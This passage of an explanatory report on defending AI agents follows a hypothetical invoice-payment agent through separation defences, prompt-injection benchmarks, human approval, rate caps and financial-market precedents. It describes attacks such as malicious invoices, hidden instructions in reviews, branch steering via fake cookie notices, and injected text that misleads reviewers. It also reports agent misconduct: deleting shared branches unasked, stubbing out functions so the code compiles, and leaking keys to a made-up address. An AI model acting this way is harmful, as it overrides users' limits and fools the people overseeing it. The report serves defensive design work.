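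| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools gives a restricted answer about each document, and a later step combines the answers | An assistant finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department | Get a malicious file counted as an invoice |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | A car dealer's chatbot looks up offers, then deletes the customer's message before quoting a price | Influence the search but not the wording of the quote |

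Map-reduce suits the payment agent because a malicious invoice can't affect how the agent reads any other invoice. But all the patterns deliberately prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and think it is more productive to ask which narrower agents are both useful and safe.

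### What separation costs

Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on part of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks. They combined 57 tasks involving bank accounts, workplace messages and travel bookings with attacks to make 389 test cases. An attacking model had six rounds to improve each malicious text, and its only feedback was how often the text worked. The table gives results for an older and a newer small model from OpenAI.

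| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Reminder (warns the model before each tool result) | 68.4% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 59.6% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 5.4% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 63.2% | 49.4% | 84.2% | 5.1% |
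| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 47.4% | 15.4% | 50.9% | 2.8% |
| DataFilter (model that removes instructions) | 64.9% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent (permissions for each task) | 63.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT (compares actions with a plan) | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE (checks the origin of sensitive values) | 59.6% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

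CaMeL stopped every attack on the older model, but the agent then completed only 26.3% of its tasks. Another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, had the largest drop in task completion, from 89.5% to 38.6%. In the banking tasks, which are the closest to the payment agent's work, no attack succeeded against CaMeL on any of the five models tested. All the successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with CaMeL were in the travel tasks.

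With GPT-5.4-mini, a one-sentence reminder did almost as well as CaMeL against attacks and didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. Few companies would choose CaMeL on these figures alone, but they come from only six rounds of attack. Nasr and colleagues tried much harder and beat similar prompt-based defences more than 95% of the time, though they didn't test any design like CaMeL. A reminder protects an agent only until someone finds wording that gets past it. CaMeL relies on tracking where data came from, and an attacker can't change the source of an account number by rewording the invoice.

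Small differences in the table mean little because each figure comes from a single run, and one task can change it by nearly two percentage points. So PromptGuard probably didn't make GPT-5.4-mini better at completing tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, cite earlier losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo but consider the usual comparison unfair, because it requires the defended agent to finish without any human approval while letting the undefended one take actions that a careful company would want a person to check. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals. Separation looks better on this measure because the labels show which actions are safe to take without approval. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the security policies into account when planning. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were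 allowed, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Separation also uses more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured the increase for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its version of CaMeL processed 1.88 times as much text as the undefended agent, and its version of FIDES processed 29.6 times as much. CaMeL calls its planner once, whereas FIDES calls its own at every step with the whole history.

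If the payment agent cost 5 cents an invoice without a defense, processing 200 invoices a day would cost $10. CaMeL's cost multiple would raise that to about $19, and FIDES's would raise it to $296. The real cost of FIDES would probably be much lower, because paying an invoice takes far fewer steps than most computer tasks. Even with CaMeL, the tasks the agent could no longer complete would cost more than the computing, because clerks would have to do them.

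### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

CaMeL works when the planner can write the whole program before the system reads any emails. The planner can do this for "pay this bill" but not for "do what John's email asks", because the steps for the second request depend on the email's contents.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way. It presents 60 tasks that all require such changes, covering shopping, software projects and daily life. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a login request on a checkout page.

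CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53%. The detectors PIGuard and ProtectAI cut completion to 12% or less because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. DRIFT, which can revise its plan, completed 30% to 37% with the three stronger models.

A company might get more from CaMeL than its result of zero suggests. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so a design got no credit for passing hard cases to a person. CaMeL also needs policies written for each kind of work, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their tests on these tasks.

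*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by dropping the fixed plan. The agent reads everything and chooses its own steps, but separate software checks the sensitive values in each action. Before the agent starts, a model that is given only trusted information, mainly the user's request, specifies where each value may come from. A payee might have to appear in the request itself, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the user's own records. When the agent tries to act, the software looks for the exact value in those places and rejects partial matches, so a trusted text that mentions notevil.com doesn't permit evil.com.

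In one test with no attacker, a user asked an agent to send some SSH keys (a type of login credential) to Alice Miller, whose address was in the user's inbox. DRIFT blocked the agent from reading the keys because that step didn't match its plan. PFI, another design that hides untrusted text, caused a leak by hiding Alice's address from its own planner, which made one up and sent the keys there. With ROPE, the agent found the real address and used it.

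On the AgentDyn tasks, ROPE cut the success rate of a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%, but task completion also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. The AutoDojo paper, which shares several authors with the ROPE paper, reports 43.3% completion and 2.1% attack success for ROPE with the same model and a similar attack. The exact trade-off is therefore uncertain, but in both papers ROPE completes more tasks than DRIFT, which completes 18.3%.

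ROPE guarantees where a value came from, but not that the agent uses it properly. A malicious invoice from Birch might cause the agent to pay Birch what the company owes Acme, and ROPE would allow the payment because both accounts are in the company's records. ROPE can also reject correct values that the agent has calculated. If Acme sends a $1,150 invoice with a $50 credit note, the correct payment is $1,100. When the policy restricts amounts, ROPE will block that payment if the $1,100 figure doesn't appear in any document.

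### Web pages and computer screens

Separation is harder for agents that use websites. A payment tool only makes payments, but a click might follow a link or delete an account. Web pages also mix trusted and untrusted text, which *Prismata* (2026) calls the "web entanglement problem". In its example, a user asks an agent to order a shop's best-reviewed bow, and an attacker has hidden instructions in a review. The agent needs the reviews to choose the bow, so a defence has to separate the shop's own text from its customers', but an attacker can try to manipulate that step too.

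In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the website's operator labels each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and lists who may see any private parts. The agent's software then hides untrusted and private text from the main model. If the model requests that text, the software limits which actions the model can take afterwards without the user's approval.

The researchers built 28 linked websites and tested SPIDES with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate the worst case, they let the attacker choose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES. By comparison, 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which controls the movement of data between sites, and 5% to 7% succeeded against UCM, which hides text written by a site's users. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

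This is a strong result, but it depends on correct labels, which the researchers' own websites had. Operators of real websites would have to add them, and may see little reason to until many of their customers use such agents. Mistakes would also be dangerous, because SPIDES treats unlabelled text as trusted on any site the user has listed as trustworthy. A shop that forgot to label its reviews would let any reviewer influence the agent.

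An agent that operates a whole computer may not even have a page's code to label. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program in advance to handle every screen it might encounter. The program uses a separate vision model to check, for example, whether a cookie notice is showing. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

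The approach worked better than one might expect from a planner that can't see. An undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically checked tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. With separation, the agent completed 31 of those 109 on its first plan, and 62 when it could try five plans and only the best one counted. Outside a benchmark, someone would have to recognise which plan had worked, and a failed attempt might already have changed or deleted files.

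Fixed plans are also vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". An attacker puts a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's approved plan has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and arrives at a malicious site without departing from the plan. The researchers tried checking the vision model's answers against the page's code and against a second vision model, but neither method reliably stopped the attacks.

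### False facts, faulty policies and broad permissions

Branch steering works because the agent has to rely on information about the world that an attacker can falsify. The payment agent has the same weakness. If Acme bills for 50 boxes of paper, as ordered, but delivers only 40, the account is right, the amount matches the order and CaMeL allows the payment. Accountants traditionally prevent this by also comparing the invoice with a record of what arrived. The agent could do the same, as long as the record comes from the company's warehouse and not from Acme.

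Separation also depends on people writing good policies. Suppose the company requires every account number to come from its supplier records, then gives the agent a new tool for updating suppliers' phone numbers without noticing that the tool can also change their bank account numbers. A malicious invoice gets the agent to replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's. When a genuine invoice from that supplier arrives, the agent takes the number from the company's records, so the payment passes the check and goes to the attacker.

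In the ROPE paper, Ma and colleagues prove that their system prevents this under certain conditions. Any tool that writes to a trusted record must check new values at least as strictly as the tools that later use them. The company must also have listed every tool and every value that could cause harm. The company in the example overlooked what the new tool could change, so its list was incomplete. For the experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list and the researchers reviewed it.

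Users can undo much of this protection by granting an agent access to everything. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants. Some developers offer one-time access to sensitive information, or a logged-out mode in which the agent can't use the user's accounts. The Forum also suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them immediately after. But it acknowledges that this is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day, which are a large part of an agent's appeal.

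Software could handle such permissions automatically for the payment agent. When an invoice matches an open order, the software could allow one payment to that supplier, up to the value of the order, and cancel the permission after the payment. A personal assistant's tasks rarely come with an order to check against, so its user has to decide what each task needs and may find it easier to allow everything.

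## Requiring human approval

Software can check that an invoice matches an order, but it can't judge whether a supplier's reason for a higher price is honest. Companies usually leave such decisions to a person. This works only if the person reads each request properly, and people who approve requests all day often don't.

### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the results afterwards and reverse any mistakes. A clerk overseeing the payment agent could approve each payment in advance, watch the payments go out and stop the agent if something looks wrong, or check the day's payments at five o'clock and try to recall the bad ones.

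Requiring approval beforehand can prevent even the first bad payment, but every good payment has to wait. Interrupting the agent works only if the clerk can keep up, which is doubtful at 20 payments a minute. Reviewing payments afterwards doesn't slow the agent, and a clerk who sees the whole day's payments at once may notice ten nearly identical bills. But the company then has to undo the mistakes, and a bank often can't recover money that a thief has already moved elsewhere.

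Programmers are in a better position, because their tools keep earlier versions of their work. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result afterwards.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for departments to include a human check whenever an agent's action would change something, for example by sending a message, spending money or updating a record. Actions are exempt if their impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse them. The guide also calls for a log of everything the agent does, kept where the agent can't alter it, because nobody can reverse an action they don't know about.

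### Graduated autonomy

A company can start an agent with little autonomy and give it more as its record improves. The Canadian guide illustrates four levels with the example of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it schedules the meeting itself and tells the user. At the highest, it can also reschedule within set limits when people's plans change.

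The payment agent might spend its first month drafting payments, then pay bills under $100 by itself, then bills under $500. To decide when to raise the limit, the company can use a rule of thumb from statistics:

*highest plausible error rate after n checks with no errors ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If a clerk checks 3,000 drafts, about a month's work for the agent, and finds no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below 0.1%. But this result is very weak evidence about attacks, because a dishonest supplier can send legitimate $80 bills for a year and wait for the limit to rise.

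The record is also only as reliable as the clerk's checking. If the clerk approved all 3,000 drafts without reading them, the approvals are no evidence that the agent does the job well. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the user may just be tired. The Canadian guide suggests that experts occasionally do the agent's task by hand and compare the results, which would give the company a more reliable record.

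An agent should lose autonomy faster than it gains it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

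As users gain experience, they tend to give agents more freedom. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of Anthropic's research on Claude Code, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing approval with supervision, although The Greek Courier's reprint of the research (2026) cautions that some may only be changing a default setting they never liked.

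Most companies are still at the lower levels. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a survey of 500 large organisations in which almost 60% said that even their most advanced agents do simple, rules-based tasks.

### Who decides which actions need approval

The company should decide which actions need approval. Software outside the agent should enforce the requirement, as with a spending cap, so that a hijacked agent can't skip it.

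An agent can also misjudge when to ask for approval even if nobody has attacked it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. It probably treated the deletion as part of the task, so it would have had no reason to ask.

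Auto mode sorts actions by fixed rules before any reach the classifier. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does editing files inside the project, because the user can undo the edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision.

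The agent can still help spot cases that the rules miss. Anthropic regards training models to ask when they are unsure as a safety measure alongside outside controls, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The agent should therefore be able to add approval requests but never remove them.

Letting each user write the rules worked badly in an experiment that Yan (2026) describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

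Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Others first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they blocked only about 40%. This second group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. That approval rate may be high partly because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see those requests. For the payment agent, having a finance manager set the rules once would be safer than letting each clerk choose.

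### The reviewer's workload

Approval becomes expensive when an agent works quickly:

*reviewers needed = actions per hour × share needing approval × minutes per review ÷ 60*

If an agent proposes 600 actions an hour and each takes a minute to review, ten reviewers must work without breaks to keep up. The company could require approval only for actions that are irreversible or involve a lot of money. The shares in this table are hypothetical.

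| Actions that need approval | Requests per hour | Reviewers needed | Actions per hour that nobody approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 10 | 0 |
| Those that change something (20%) | 120 | 2 | 480 |
| Those that are irreversible or high-value (5%) | 30 | 0.5 | 570 |

Real reviewers may take less than a minute. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary approval prompt and 33 seconds with one that explained the consequences. At those speeds, 600 actions an hour would need about three reviewers with the ordinary prompt and six with the explanatory one. If one person runs several agents at once, even more reviewers are needed. Vorwerck (2026) calls human review the bottleneck in that situation in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic.

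If the company reviews only the irreversible or high-value 5%, and one in 1,000 of the other actions is harmful, a harmful action will get through about every hour and three-quarters. Most of these should be minor, such as an invoice filed under the wrong supplier. But a fraudster can bill just under the review threshold, and several harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm. For example, an agent might read a confidential file, copy part of it into a report and give the report an ordinary name, all without approval. The reviewer then sees only a request to email a routine-looking report.

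The payment agent handles 154 invoices a day, slow enough for a company to review every payment. A clerk who spends a minute approving each one needs about two and a half hours, compared with almost 13 hours to process the invoices by hand at five minutes each. The company therefore keeps four-fifths of the time the agent saves, even with full approval.

### How often reviewers stop a bad action

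Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's article on building auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they are paying attention.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 48% of users said they read permission requests carefully, while 21% said they approve by default and 34% said they have become less careful over time. One participant complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

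This decline is called approval fatigue. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Three experiments measured how often people stop bad requests, and the results differ widely.

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common bad requests were | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
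| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 20 volunteers | Half | 75.8% |

One likely reason for the gap is that people check more carefully when bad requests are common. Someone who sees an attack in every second request soon becomes suspicious, but Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, as a real user would. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At one request a minute, each of the ten reviewers in the example would reach 50 prompts within the first hour.

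The 13.6% may still be too pessimistic. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default, and the study supported that decision.

Technical knowledge doesn't seem to help people much in noticing attacks. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate to hire, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. With an ordinary security notice on the screen, only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and IT professionals did no better than the rest. An alert that interrupted the work raised the figure to 25%. Some people who missed the attack said the warnings had made them feel safer.

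Fatigue also leads people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

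### Misleading the reviewer

An attacker who controls what the agent reads may also influence what the reviewer reads. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice containing instructions for the payment agent to describe a transfer as "Acme Paper, $1,150, new account confirmed by phone". No one has phoned Acme, but a clerk who sees only this summary has no reason to refuse.

When a clerk is asked to approve a payment, the approval screen should take the payee, account and amount from the payment software, which holds the details of what will be sent. The screen should also show whether the account differs from the one on record. If any of these details changes after the clerk approves, the software should require a new approval.

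Accurate details in an approval request are sometimes not enough to reveal a problem. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Every part of the request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

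Their alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows where the file came from, and states that sending it would give the auditor the raw data. A separate monitor records this history without relying on the agent's account. Participants approved 24% of unsafe requests with the new prompt, compared with 55% with the ordinary one. A plain list of all the agent's actions reduced this to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from giving participants the facts. The further improvement from organising those facts could be due to chance.

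The better prompt has drawbacks too. It took twice as long to read as the ordinary one, and participants approved 86% of legitimate requests instead of 92%. It can also mislead people if the monitor makes a mistake, because a confident but wrong explanation may be worse than none.

### Fewer requests

The best way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Developers can run the agent in a sandbox, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, or have software make routine decisions.

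Auto mode does this with a quick filter that blocks anything doubtful, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter blocked. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the two together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

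In the study with paid testers, people caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people blocked only six of the remaining 116. Adding a human check to every command would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Results from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

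OpenAI's Codex also passes some approvals to a separate reviewing agent, as Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, this reviewer cut the success rate of prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode.

Automatic review gives users less insight into what the agent may do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely inspect or control. Hossain and colleagues' monitor is easier to inspect because it compares each action with a restriction the user wrote. When the monitor could block actions by itself, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacks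 instead of 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104.

Referring only the suspicious actions to a person doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants. Those ten included all seven actions that the user hadn't requested, and the participants approved 46% of these unrequested actions.

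### The work that approval prevents

Requiring human approval would keep people from attempting some projects at all. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner alone supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and the work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, and says the team would never have done it that way.

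The agents saved their work in 6,502 batches, with a peak of 695 in one hour. A person spending one minute on each batch would have needed 108 hours to approve them all, or almost ten hours a day for the whole project, and a minute is far too short to read most of them. If each batch took ten separate steps, approving every step at the same pace would have taken one person 27 working weeks.

Sumner read the agents' output, looked for recurring mistakes, and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, the agents began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which Sumner also corrected. Other copies of Claude reviewed every change. The only formal human approval came at the end, when Sumner confirmed that all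 the tests had passed, with none skipped, before adding the new code to the main version.

The new version had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but there is outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) inspected an ordinary copy of Claude Code and found it running on that version.

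This project suited light supervision unusually well. The agents worked on a separate copy of the code, so no mistakes reached users before the final approval, and more than a million automatic checks showed whether the new code behaved like the old. The agents also worked mainly from the team's own code rather than strangers' emails. The payment agent has none of these advantages, and approving its payments takes only a few hours a day.

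People do sometimes stop serious mistakes. One participant in the study by Salerno and colleagues described an agent that asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. Some of the 52 actions in Anthropic's test set came from sessions in which an employee had refused permission. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly distrusted a computer's warning of American missiles. But in 2003, US Patriot missile crews trusted their computers' warnings and shot down friendly aircraft.

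Requests like the one to delete a drive are rare and obviously serious, which makes them good candidates for human approval. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on. For the payment agent, the equivalent is a change to a supplier's bank account. A clerk who gets three such requests a day has time to phone each supplier at the number already on file.

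## Limiting speed with rate caps, delays and automatic halts

A clerk has time to phone a supplier to confirm a new bank account, but nobody can approve each order from a program that trades thousands of times a second. Financial markets have the longest record of regulating fast automated systems that compete with one another. Brokers check and cap orders before they reach the market, and exchanges halt trading when prices move too far. Some exchanges also deliberately delay orders, or collect them in batches so that traders gain little from being the fastest.

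The simplest cap is a rate limit, which engineers often build as a "token bucket". Software adds tokens to the bucket at a steady rate until it is full. Each action uses one token, and an agent without tokens has to wait.

*most actions possible in t minutes = size of the bucket + tokens added per minute × t*

Suppose the payment agent has a bucket of 20 tokens and gains one every three minutes. It can clear a morning backlog of 20 invoices at once and make up to 180 payments in an eight-hour day, which covers its usual 154. If the company notices a hijacker after half an hour, the hijacker can have made at most 30 payments. The cap lowers the harm per minute in the expected-loss model, but something else still has to stop the agent.

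### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to that account, at 2:32 p.m. New York time a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

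The program had a poorly designed speed limit. It was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so if trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, its sales target would rise from 900 to 4,500. Fast-trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that these firms traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds.

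None of these programs had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' behaviour didn't change when prices fell. The fast traders and the slower market makers (firms that make money by standing ready to buy and sell) together never held more than 6,000 contracts, but the fund wanted to sell more than twelve times that number.

At 2:45:28 the E-mini's price fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange. This set off an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. When the exchange's software detected that a chain of these orders would move the price by more than 6 points, it stopped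 E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning, and the price began to recover.

The five-second pause gave other programs time to send buy orders, though it was too short for most people to understand what had happened. The recovery is good evidence for pauses, but it comes from only one event, and prices might have recovered anyway. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose.

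Individual shares kept falling after the pause because the stock exchanges had no common rule for stopping. Many firms had set their own software to withdraw when prices moved too far, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes. This was sensible for each firm but left few real buyers. Some orders were then filled at placeholder prices that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to trade at them, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require uniform price limits and brief pauses across all markets. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the contrast between its market and the stock exchanges supports its argument.

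In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, an individual trader in London, with "spoofing", placing orders to mislead others and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. On the day of the crash, Sarao's program had kept up to about $200 million of sell orders just above the market price, changing them more than 19,000 times. The CFTC held him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between sellers and buyers. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016.

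He was guilty of spoofing, but that doesn't mean he caused the crash. He turned the program off about five minutes before the pause, while prices were still falling, and had used similar tactics on many days without a crash. The researchers Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later concluded that his spoofing was very unlikely to have caused it, and blamed the large sale in an already unsettled market. His fake orders may have weakened that market slightly. Whether or not they contributed to the crash, his program would have exceeded a limit on canceled orders per completed trade, because none of its fake orders led to a trade.

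### Knight Capital and the checks before an order

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update that a technician copied to only seven of the company's eight order-routing servers.

The eighth server still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused a setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the old code. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending orders to the market for each of them. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares.

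Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, the firm's system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. After the open, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up, but their monitoring software had no automatic alarm and didn't display the limits. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

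The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up buying about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and selling about $3.15 billion that it didn't own. If those positions built up at a steady pace, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and an enforced limit would have stopped the server in under a second. The account also held other kinds of positions, and a strict limit might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the server within a minute.

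US rules already required such a control. Since 2011, the SEC's market-access rule has required brokers with direct exchange access to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and duplicate orders. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

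Knight's compliance department had concluded that the company satisfied the rule after listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked, without considering how the order router might fail. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the real market, but it fixed little beyond that fault. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that the SEC's penalty was $12 million, in its first enforcement action under the rule. That was under 3% of Knight's loss from the router failure, so the loss was probably the stronger deterrent.

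The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more detailed. Firms must test their algorithms, limit their prices, order sizes and number of messages, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once with a "kill" function. Their monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Under a rule that fits Knight's case almost exactly, a firm's system must also switch off a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times and keep it off until a named person turns it back on.

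The EU also requires exchanges to be able to reject orders outside set limits, slow the flow of orders, halt trading when prices jump, and cap the ratio of orders to completed trades. An exchange doesn't have to rely on each firm's controls, so a mistake has to get past two sets of checks run by different organisations.

Checks can still fail when a person is allowed to override them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order and created one for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a selling algorithm. The trader had dismissed a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order, and British regulators later fined it £61.6 million. A limit that rejected the whole order would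 have been safer than a warning and would rarely have stopped a legitimate sale.

The EU's repetition rule could apply to the payment agent unchanged. If the agent pays the same supplier three times in an hour, the payment software could switch the agent off until a clerk has reviewed the payments. Few honest suppliers send three separate bills in an hour, and those that do can wait for the review.

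### When to halt trading

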